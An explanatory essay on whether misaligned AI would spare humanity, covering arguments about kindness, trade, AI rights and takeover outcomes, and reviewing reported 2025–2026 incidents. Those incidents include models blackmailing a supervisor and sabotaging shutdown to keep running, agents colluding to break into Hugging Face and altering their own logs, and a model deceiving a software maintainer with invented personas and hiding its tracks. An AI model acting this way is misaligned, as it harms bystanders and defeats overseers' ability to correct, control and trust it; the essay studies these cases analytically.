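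He also argues that minds are messy. People have many separate preferences, and the more preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one is kind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each preference has a one in a thousand chance of being kind, independently of the others. A mind with 100 preferences then has about a 10 per cent chance of having at least one kind preference. With 1,000 preferences the chance is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. One preference among 5,000 would probably carry far more than a trillionth of the weight.

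The result depends heavily on the assumed chance that any one preference is kind. If that chance were only one in a billion, a mind with 5,000 preferences would have about a one in 200,000 chance of any kindness. The calculation also assumes that the preferences are independent, which may not be true if they come out of the same training.

Yudkowsky thinks kindness is rare because ours depended on so many accidents of human history. Early humans, for example, had to trade favours but couldn't keep exact track of who owed them what, and they used empathy to predict one another. Christiano counts about ten such accidents in Yudkowsky's account and replies that a long list makes our kindness look less like a fluke than a single accident would. If ten unrelated things each made us a little kinder, other minds will probably have a few such influences of their own. AIs, for instance, learn by imitating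 people, and their training usually rewards them for treating people well.

Soares doubts that rewarding an AI for kind behaviour would make it kind. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and so have more children, but other traits could have done the same, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that others could easily read. He also suspects that people imagine someone else's pain with much the same mental machinery they use to feel their own. An AI built differently might predict our pain accurately without responding to it as we do.

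Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped our kindness while our ancestors were not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness were often a serious disadvantage in training, the AI would eventually lose it. He says such considerations might lower the chance that an AI would care slightly about people to 50 per cent or somewhat less, but that a figure near zero "seems like a joke". One kind species is too little evidence for a precise estimate, but he is right that it counts against being nearly certain that AI won't care.

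### Concern for something that isn't quite us

Soares accepts that an AI might need to give us only a trillionth of its resources, provided it spent that share in precisely the right way. He thinks the right way is almost as hard to specify for a trillionth as for the whole amount, just as a recipe for one biscuit is as long as a recipe for a million.

An AI that wanted to satisfy weaker agents' preferences might simply grant their wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. It would also have to decide what a baby's preferences were, and whether to let the baby grow up. Soares suspects that even humans don't have the simple kindness that Christiano describes. He guesses that if people met a young alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every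 fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become creatures that understood friendship. Even if giving people what they want took very few resources, an AI might prefer to use those resources for something slightly different.

Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the exchange, expects the idea of kindness to existing creatures to break down as an AI comes to understand the world better. He compares this to how modern people don't feel cruel for neglecting the gods and plant spirits of earlier societies, because they no longer think in those terms. An AI that cared about something human-like might similarly prefer an idealized version, such as a mind much better than ours at producing internet text.

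Christiano replies that most people trying to help another species would ask it what it wanted, and would try something else if the creatures hated the proposed help. He thinks this takes only enough respect for what the creatures say to avoid an outcome they consider as bad as death, not an elaborate theory of anyone's true interests.

This is a good answer about survival. Knowing that people don't want to die takes far less information than knowing what would make their lives go well, and almost everything humans have written makes it clear that they don't want to die. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with random goals might keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred, and he put the support for this at one in a thousand or more. But people whom an AI had reshaped to suit itself would have lost control over their future, even if each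 of them had agreed to every step.

### Models that learned from people

Much of that exchange was about minds in general, but today's language models are first trained to imitate people. This makes a model able to produce roughly the range of kindness found in books and on the internet, and developers then train it to be helpful and harmless. It should therefore start closer to kindness than a mind with random goals.

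As with moral understanding, a model's kind words don't prove that it has a kind motive. But a model that was mostly faking kindness could still care enough about people to give them a trillionth of its resources. It would lack that much concern only if its kindness were almost entirely fake.

Learning from human writing does not guarantee that an AI will be kind, though. Humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and millions of ordinary people followed each. People can also be very kind to those they count as their own while disregarding outsiders. A model that learned this pattern might be generous to other AIs and treat humans as outsiders.

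Competition could also gradually eliminate an AI's slight concern for people. If AIs build other AIs, the ones that are best at seizing resources will tend to multiply, and caring about humans doesn't help them do that. Greenblatt replies that an AI which mostly wants long-run power will do whatever it needs to keep up, even if it also cares slightly about people. That concern would barely hold it back, since an AI that devoted a billionth of its resources to people in each of a thousand generations would end up only about a millionth smaller than a rival that devoted nothing. Greenblatt makes an exception for an all-out race between AIs, in which keeping people alive might take more than a billionth of an AI's resources.

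### Respecting boundaries without caring

An AI might also leave people alone without caring about them. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, suggested strict non-intervention as a first approximation to kindness. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, give the system some resources and let it run. This avoids much of Soares's objection, because the AI would only have to know which outside influences counted as interference, not what was good for anyone. Nesov added that a civilization left alone in this way could still harm itself, for example by building a dangerous AI.

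The protection depends on where the AI draws the boundary. A boundary around each human body would stop it from taking people apart but not from taking the sunlight their crops need. A boundary around the Earth, its climate and its sunlight would protect us much better, but an AI that wanted resources would have a reason to prefer the narrower one. Human property law is similarly narrow in protecting a homeowner's fence but not the territory of the hedgehog that lives behind it.

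It is also unclear why an AI would respect boundaries. If it valued them for their own sake, training would have to instil that value too, and it might be no easier to get right than kindness. If it respected them because trespassers were punished, it might do so only for neighbours that could punish it.

### Comparative advantage

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them if it gains by trading with them. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, which Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

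| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 30 of each without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| What it makes with trade | 15 hot dogs and 60 buns | 45 hot dogs |
| Time needed with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Sylvania sends 15 hot dogs to Freedonia and gets 30 buns in return, so each country ends up with 30 of both. Freedonia saves an hour and Sylvania saves five. Freedonia makes hot dogs faster than Sylvania, but it could make 2.25 buns in the time each hot dog takes. Sylvania gives up only 1.5 buns per hot dog, so it has what economists call a comparative advantage in hot dogs. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog benefits both countries, and here they trade at 2.

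Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but denies that it shows an AI would always do better to trade with us, however superior it became. His reason is that the calculation assumes both sides go on existing. The calculation also leaves out what Freedonia could do with Sylvania's land. If taking the land let Freedonia do all its work in 10 per cent less time, it would save 2.6 hours, compared with 1 hour from trade.

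Comparative advantage doesn't imply that a superintelligence would get more of what it wants by leaving Earth's sunlight to people and trading with them than by using the sunlight itself. The horses that cars replaced still had a comparative advantage in something, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of feeding them. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers wouldn't necessarily have become richer by leaving Native Americans their land and trading with them peacefully, because the land could be worth more to the settlers than the labour of the people living on it.

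Even if people had something the AI wanted, it might give them little in return. Bernard Arnault might enjoy an Oreo enough to pay $77 for it if he had to, but shops sell them for much less.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Matthew Barnett objected that this leaves out the effort of taking things by force. People would fight very hard to avoid being taken apart for their atoms, and an attacker would have to overcome the laws and institutions that protect them. In the example, Freedonia gains 1.6 hours more from conquest than from trade, so it should prefer peace if a war would use up more than 1.6 hours. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to develop technology that lets it kill people using fewer resources than it would need to trade with them. Barnett's argument therefore gives an AI that has just escaped more reason to spare people than it gives one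 with overwhelming power.

Some partnerships in nature survive a large difference in power. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys make rodents easier for the wolves to find. People could probably wipe out honeybees, but they look after them because bees pollinate crops.

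The partnerships we can observe between humans and other species are the ones that lasted, and many species that had nothing to offer us are extinct. Bees are safe partly because we have no cheaper way to pollinate orchards, which might not be true of a superintelligence with good robots. Bees are also no freer than cattle, since beekeepers decide where the hives go and take much of the honey. Some people who find these examples reassuring accept that AIs might domesticate us. They suggest that this need not be a catastrophe if we lived as comfortably as pet cats, though we would still be disempowered.

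### Giving AIs something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law could make peace between humans and AIs more profitable than war. It considers AIs that are at least somewhat misaligned, can think strategically and have a real but uncertain chance of defeating humanity.

Companies own such AIs and can delete or retrain them at will. An owner has a reason to replace an AI that shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals with one that shares 80 per cent, because the second is worth much more. These percentages are invented, and only their order matters. The AI has a reason to prevent its replacement, and the authorities would side with the owner. Salib and Goldstein therefore treat humans and AIs as two players who can each either attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting AIs down or retraining them.

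| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 for each side | 5,000 for AIs, 0 for humans |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 for AIs, 5,000 for humans | 3,000 for each side |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Either way, the AIs do better by attacking, and so do humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would each get 3,000 if both held back. Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose.

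Giving AIs a right not to be deleted is the obvious remedy, but a fragile one. People could still make them work, but would have to treat them better. In one version of the model, AIs that obey get a payoff of 1,500 instead of nothing, and humans keep 3,500. The AIs then do better by obeying than by attacking, and humans do better by using them than by leaving them alone. But if an attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that amount would work, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000. The AIs might also expect humans to take the right away later.

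Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. A contract between humans and AIs not to exterminate each other would be worthless, since there might be no courts left to enforce it after an attack. Courts could, however, enforce small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In their model, each side gains only 3 from a deal but can keep making deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

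That total depends on how much the players care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and suggest, too optimistically, that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. If each deal were worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, because the players preferred to have things sooner, even an endless series would add up to only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. The loss per deal would have to be below 0.06 per cent for trade to be worth more than attacking. An AI that made millions of deals a year could meet that condition even if it were quite impatient, but an AI that made a few large ones might not.

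In the model, an attacker also gets 5,000 no matter how many deals it has already made. A real AI could trade for years, keep what it had earned and then attack, so people's safety would depend on future deals. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation emerges only if the game has no fixed end. If both sides knew that people would have nothing left to offer after a certain date, the AI would have a reason to attack then, and people would have a reason to attack first.

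Even in the version with contracts, a player that expects an attack should still attack. Peace therefore requires each side to believe that the other will choose it, and Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by signalling that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a group that could do everything the other did better and more cheaply.

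### Very large differences in power

Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to sell long after AIs surpass them at every task. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might do her own tax return in half an hour. But she could earn $500 from legal work in that time, so she should pay a slower accountant $300 to do the return. Likewise, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to look after its servers, so that it could use all its computing power to search for primes.

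An AI could copy itself, so it wouldn't be short of time as the lawyer is. Whether it hired people would depend on what it was short of. If it lacked computer chips, it could pay people in food, medicine and energy, because people don't need chips to live. If it lacked energy, people would be using what it needed most, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to take over the power supply and let people starve. For example, it takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight on cropland to grow the 100 watts of food that one technician needs. Solar panels on the same land might produce 2,000 watts of electricity. If a robot could do the technician's job on 1,000 watts, the AI could run two robots in place of one technician.

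The chance of winning matters as much as the value of trade. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything and each side had an even chance of winning. Each would expect to get 40 per cent by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40 per cent. If the AI instead had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, it would expect about 98 per cent by fighting, so people could hope for at most about 2 per cent by agreement.

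Salib and Goldstein mention that people could make a takeover less attractive to an AI with a "dead hand" system, which would automatically destroy resources the AI wanted if it won. The threat might deter the AI, but only if it couldn't find or disable the system, and an accident could be disastrous.

They admit that legal rights make no difference to an AI strong enough to ignore the damage of war and the benefits of trade. If the first AIs to be considered for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They also accept that rights could help a weaker AI become that powerful, because it could spend its earnings on weapons or making itself more intelligent. They answer that, without rights, such an AI would attack anyway, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. But a delay could harm people if they might have won the earlier war and would certainly lose the later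 one.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs could not improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Once AIs own property, courts can fine them for breaking these rules, but only if people can detect violations and collect the fines. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also favours cooperation with AIs, but warns that humans can't enforce any such balance once AIs surpass them. It adds that some conditions for cooperation are missing today. For instance, developers can't read their AIs' goals, and AIs have no recourse against people who break their word.

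*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a similar game, in which people either trust an AI or try to stop it first. If the AI expects to lose from a confrontation, an outcome in which people trust it and it cooperates can be stable. If it expects to gain or break even, the only stable outcome is conflict. To prevent conflict, legal rights would therefore have to change what the AI expects to gain from a confrontation, and they would have less effect on that as its advantage grew.

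*Against Coercion* (2026) considers why a superintelligence would remain loyal once it had its rights. It proposes that AIs should own the computers they need and their weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. AIs would then value the agreement partly because it protected them from one another. This could give them a reason to uphold the law even if they had nothing to fear from people. But they could instead agree on rules that protected only AIs.

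People might not stay in charge even if peace held, because AIs that traded lawfully could gradually buy most of the world's land, energy and factories. Salib and Goldstein note that this trade keeps the peace only until the AIs have bought the resources, after which people would have to live by selling their work.

### Bargains with distant civilizations

More speculatively, an AI might spare people because of a bargain with someone it could never meet. Suppose humanity has a one in ten chance of building an AI that shares its goals, and otherwise builds one whose goal is to make paperclips. If people succeeded, they could use some of their resources to make paperclips, on condition that the paperclip AI would have spared people if it had come to power. If sparing people would take a billionth of the paperclip AI's resources, people would have to offer a little over nine billionths of theirs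 to make the bargain worthwhile for the AI on average. Each side would have to predict what the other would do, because only one of them would ever exist. In other versions, the offer comes from aliens who exist somewhere out of reach.

Greenblatt counts bargains like these among the reasons an AI might keep people alive, and Christiano considers them very relevant. Soares rejects the idea that decision theory will save us this way, though he allows that distant aliens might buy copies of people who had died. Yudkowsky also mentions that an AI might store us and sell us to aliens a billion years later. Habryka finds the case for bargains stronger than the case for kindness, but he notes that people have something to offer only if they have a real chance of succeeding. It is also hard to see why the people who succeeded would pay, since they would already be safe whether or not they paid.

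A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that an AI that might one day meet alien superintelligences could spare its creators to show, using few resources, that it was trustworthy. Others replied that humans would be too weak to negotiate, so betraying us would reveal little about how the AI would treat an equal. Someone else answered that any alien that feared becoming the weaker party would still want to know how the AI had treated us.

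## What present AI systems do when people stand in the way

Since 2025, researchers have studied what present AI models do when a person stands between them and a goal, both in staged experiments and by investigating real attacks. Nobody can yet observe whether a superintelligence would spare people.

If the obstacle argument is right, a model will sometimes harm, deceive or bypass people because doing so helps it achieve another goal, and a model with unfinished work will sometimes resist being switched off. Neither behaviour would show that the model seeks power for its own sake. Keeping access it no longer needed, or resisting shutdown when it had nothing left to do, would be better evidence of that.

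The departure view predicts that a model will lose interest in people and their tasks, then stop or go elsewhere without hurting anyone. Refusing a harmful request wouldn't be evidence for this view, because a model that refuses in order to protect someone has not lost interest in people.

### Blackmail and shutdown

The best-known staged conflict comes from Anthropic's 2025 research on what it calls agentic misalignment. As Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

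The supervisor was plainly a threat to Claude, but that alone doesn't explain why Claude acted to stay on. It might have been trying to finish its work, or it might have valued its own survival. It might also have been continuing a story in which a secret affair and a deadline made blackmail the fairly obvious next step. To separate explanations like these, researchers have to vary the situation and see when the behaviour stops.

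In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, using the same command to get each new one. Partway through, it was told that its next request would run a script that shut it down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown and carried on with the maths. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

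Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user told the models to comply, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in 2 per cent of trials, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67 per cent when the user added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2 per cent when the instruction was to take priority over "literally any other instruction". Models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message, even though developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt.

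In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same set-up. They concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, and it stopped resisting once they made clear that shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, three leading models also stopped resisting when the team explained that the models should shut themselves down by asking for the next problem.

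The models stopped resisting shutdown when they were told the reason for it, which was that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped out. This was the most informative change, because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted harder.

Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour, but not quite all of it. Nobody had asked the models to sabotage anything, and it is hard to see what was still unclear to Grok 4 after the user said that shutdown should interrupt the task. Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he denies that this tells us much about a catastrophe, because the study used a single task in which nobody could get hurt, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He is right that the study falls well short of showing the strongest form of instrumental convergence, in which AIs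 pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. But it does show models treating continued operation as a means to finishing a task.

Models may also act for reasons unrelated to their tasks. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing human protectiveness or have a general aversion to harming other agents.

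### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents set up or joined an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

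Their main motive was just to avoid being disqualified for cheating. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the exercises. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and catch them, so they looked for clues about how it operated. OpenAI had apparently never switched on such a check, so the break-in gained them nothing and they could simply have submitted their answers.

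Hugging Face's staff were closest to bystanders. They couldn't switch the agents off and weren't competing with them for anything, though they held information the agents were trying to get. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most joined it. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

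An agent's pursuit of its own task explains only some of this. One agent organized hundreds of others and appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer to run risky experiments. A failed experiment would usually end the volunteer's chance of completing its own exercise, and several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to a belief that research into cheating would be broadly useful and a general inclination to help "peers". Agents that prized their own survival would not have done this. Bostrom, however, acknowledged that an agent could sacrifice itself if others would carry on with its goal.

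The agents acquired a good deal of power along the way, including administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. At least a fifth of those in the investigators' dataset showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent did so on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, but the altered records would also have misled anyone who later read them to find out what had happened.

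All of this is consistent with agents that were pursuing only a passing score for themselves and their peers, but it doesn't show how far they would have gone. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, which did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or how training had produced the behaviour.

### Attacks during Anthropic's tests

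*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did because someone had misconfigured the exercises.

Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was a simulation. After further experiments, it decided it had trusted what the models wrote too much. It now thinks they were biased towards conclusions that let them carry on, and reckless about the harm they might do.

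Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Earlier, it had wanted to open an email account. Signing up required a phone number, so it went looking for cryptocurrency with which to buy one. This search for money was instrumental convergence on about the scale of Russell's coffee robot, since the model needed only enough for the phone number.

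When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more willing to admit that it might cause harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

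The people harmed were again bystanders. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight, so the task is enough to explain what they did. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is some evidence that such attacks are rare, although the search closely examined only the 2 per cent or so of transcripts that showed enough signs of internet access.

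### Telling the model that its target is real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

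In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic described the model's conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

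The maintainer had no power over Mythos 5 and owned nothing it was trying to take, but could reject the code. The maintainer was much like the people blocking the slope in MIRI's example of an AI trying to move a ball uphill. Mythos 5 tried to get past the maintainer by deception, probably the only means it had.

AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The researchers went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, when it was relying on a written summary of its work so far. They added statements to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation.

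After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every trial, even with sixteen additions. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

So information about harm made no measurable difference to what Mythos 5 did, while a direct prohibition stopped it most of the time. Similarly, in the shutdown experiments, models that sabotaged a shutdown script mostly stopped doing so once an instruction clearly ruled it out. A model like this is fairly safe where people have foreseen what to forbid, but much less safe when it finds a harmful plan that nobody thought to mention, and a more capable model will find more of these plans.

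Mythos 5 may not have been entirely indifferent to the maintainer, although the result looks that way. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, even though human programmers use such assistants all the time. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers recorded favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

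They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they describe their evidence about causes as fairly indirect. An agent completely indifferent to harming people would not need excuses, so the bias suggests that such harm had some weight in the model's reasoning, but that the model could easily argue it away. But depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real harm.

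Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises to see how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also recorded the main reason each model gave when it did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
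| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained because it found no way to succeed, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead.

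The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of its runs. Training may have improved their values, or they may have got better at recognizing tests, and the results don't show which. In Anthropic's own simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

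### Set-up errors and role-play

Some people think these incidents mostly reveal bad testing. The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic connected its models to the internet by accident and AISI did so on purpose. He thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the models.

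AISI accepts much of this. In some runs, its instructions led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed, and it never told the models to leave outsiders alone. But it also found unauthorized actions in runs where the model had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

The set-up also doesn't easily explain the differences between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run out of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their combined 44. Some of those five may have been too weak to try. Still, human errors better explain why the models had the opportunity than why Mythos 5 used it so much more than the rest.

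Role-play is a more serious objection to the blackmail experiment. The emails were invented, and a model that recognizes the plot of a thriller may continue the story without being disposed to blackmail anyone. The 2026 incidents partly answer this objection because they involved real people. They also suggest that mistaking a real situation for fiction is itself dangerous. Mythos 5 described the maintainer, a real person, as a "persona" while trying to deceive them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say this in ordinary use.

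The evidence is still limited because all the attacks took place in hacking exercises, where someone had asked the model to break into something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about other kinds of work. A model that goes too far when told to attack a computer might behave well when told to plan a conference.

### Whether any model has withdrawn

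A few models have stopped or tried to stop. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and attacked. When it realized its mistake, it stopped immediately. This may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise, found that it couldn't, and then broke into other people's systems. At least one of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face because it considered the attack malicious.

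None of these is a case of a model losing interest in people. The research model stopped when it learned that its target was real, and OpenAI's agent objected to doing harm. The early version of Opus 4.6 harmed people after it had tried to leave. This is a small example of a problem for the departure view, since an AI that wants to stop may not be free to. The agents that ended their own runs during the Hugging Face attack were helping other agents to cheat, and their peers carried on.

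Researchers have not observed any significant behaviour that resembles an AI outgrowing humans and leaving. This is only weak evidence against the view that advanced AI might leave, because supporters of that view have far more capable machines in mind, and developers train today's models to keep working on the tasks people give them. A model that abandoned its tasks during training would score badly, and further training would discourage the behaviour.

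### Extrapolating to much stronger systems

These cases support one part of the obstacle argument fairly well. AI systems already harm and deceive people without apparent hostility, because doing so seems useful for some other goal. The cases are evidence against the view that this could happen only in a thought experiment.

But the models' goals were small and temporary. A model doesn't need to control the world's armies to pass a hacking exercise, and it has no use for whatever it has taken once the exercise is over. The investigators found no model pursuing an ambition of its own from one task to the next, which would have been much stronger evidence that AI might try to take over. Even without such an ambition, a very long or open-ended task might give a model a lasting reason to seek power. An AI told to increase a company's profits for the next ten years would have a use for power throughout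 that time.

It is also unclear whether more capable models will behave worse. In a separate analysis of cheating in its hacking exercises, AISI found that every model cheated some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Järviniemi and colleagues, however, think that greater capability may partly explain why Mythos 5 attacked more often than Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol more often than GPT-5.5. Both could be true if training largely determines whether a model is willing to harm people to complete a task, and capability determines how often a willing model finds a way.

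A low rate of attacks is less reassuring when there are many agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.3 per cent chance of taking an opportunity to attack, as Mythos 5.1 did in the simulated exercises. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is about 95 per cent. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack did not decide independently. One found a way to start extracting data, another confirmed it, and hundreds joined in. An investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and warned that it might be the last.

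Extrapolating from good behaviour is even harder. If Tarsney is right, many agents that have little reason to pursue the small, risky gains open to them now would still be tempted by near-absolute power. No test can safely offer a model a real chance to take over the world, and a model that recognized a fake chance might behave well only because it was fake. Reading a model's reasoning may not resolve this uncertainty either. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that nobody real was involved.

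## Killed, sidelined or left alone

Estimates of what would happen to people after an AI takeover rest on arguments, because nobody can test them by experiment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's probabilities of "doom", from less than 0.01 per cent for LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of them mean extinction by "doom", while others mean permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe, so the figures are not estimates of the same outcome.

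Yudkowsky's figure on the list is over 95 per cent, and he expects everyone to die. Christiano's is 46 per cent, his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave only an 11 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill most people.

At least four outcomes go by the name of doom:

- Extinction, in which nobody survives.
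- Mass death with survivors. An AI might release an engineered virus to win control, for example, killing billions and leaving the rest to live on whatever terms it allowed.
- Survival without power. Nearly everyone lives, perhaps in comfort, but AIs make every important decision.
- Survival with Earth left to us. AIs take the rest of the universe, and people go on running their own affairs here.

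The departure view predicts that AIs would leave humans alone. That outcome is more like surviving without power than it seems, because AIs that could take Earth back at any time would have power over us even if they never used it.

### How many people a takeover would kill

In Redwood Research's notes on deaths from a takeover, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, the chance of human extinction is about 25 per cent, and he expects about half of the people now alive to die. The second figure is an average over futures that range from hardly anyone dying to everyone dying. He warns that the topic is very speculative.

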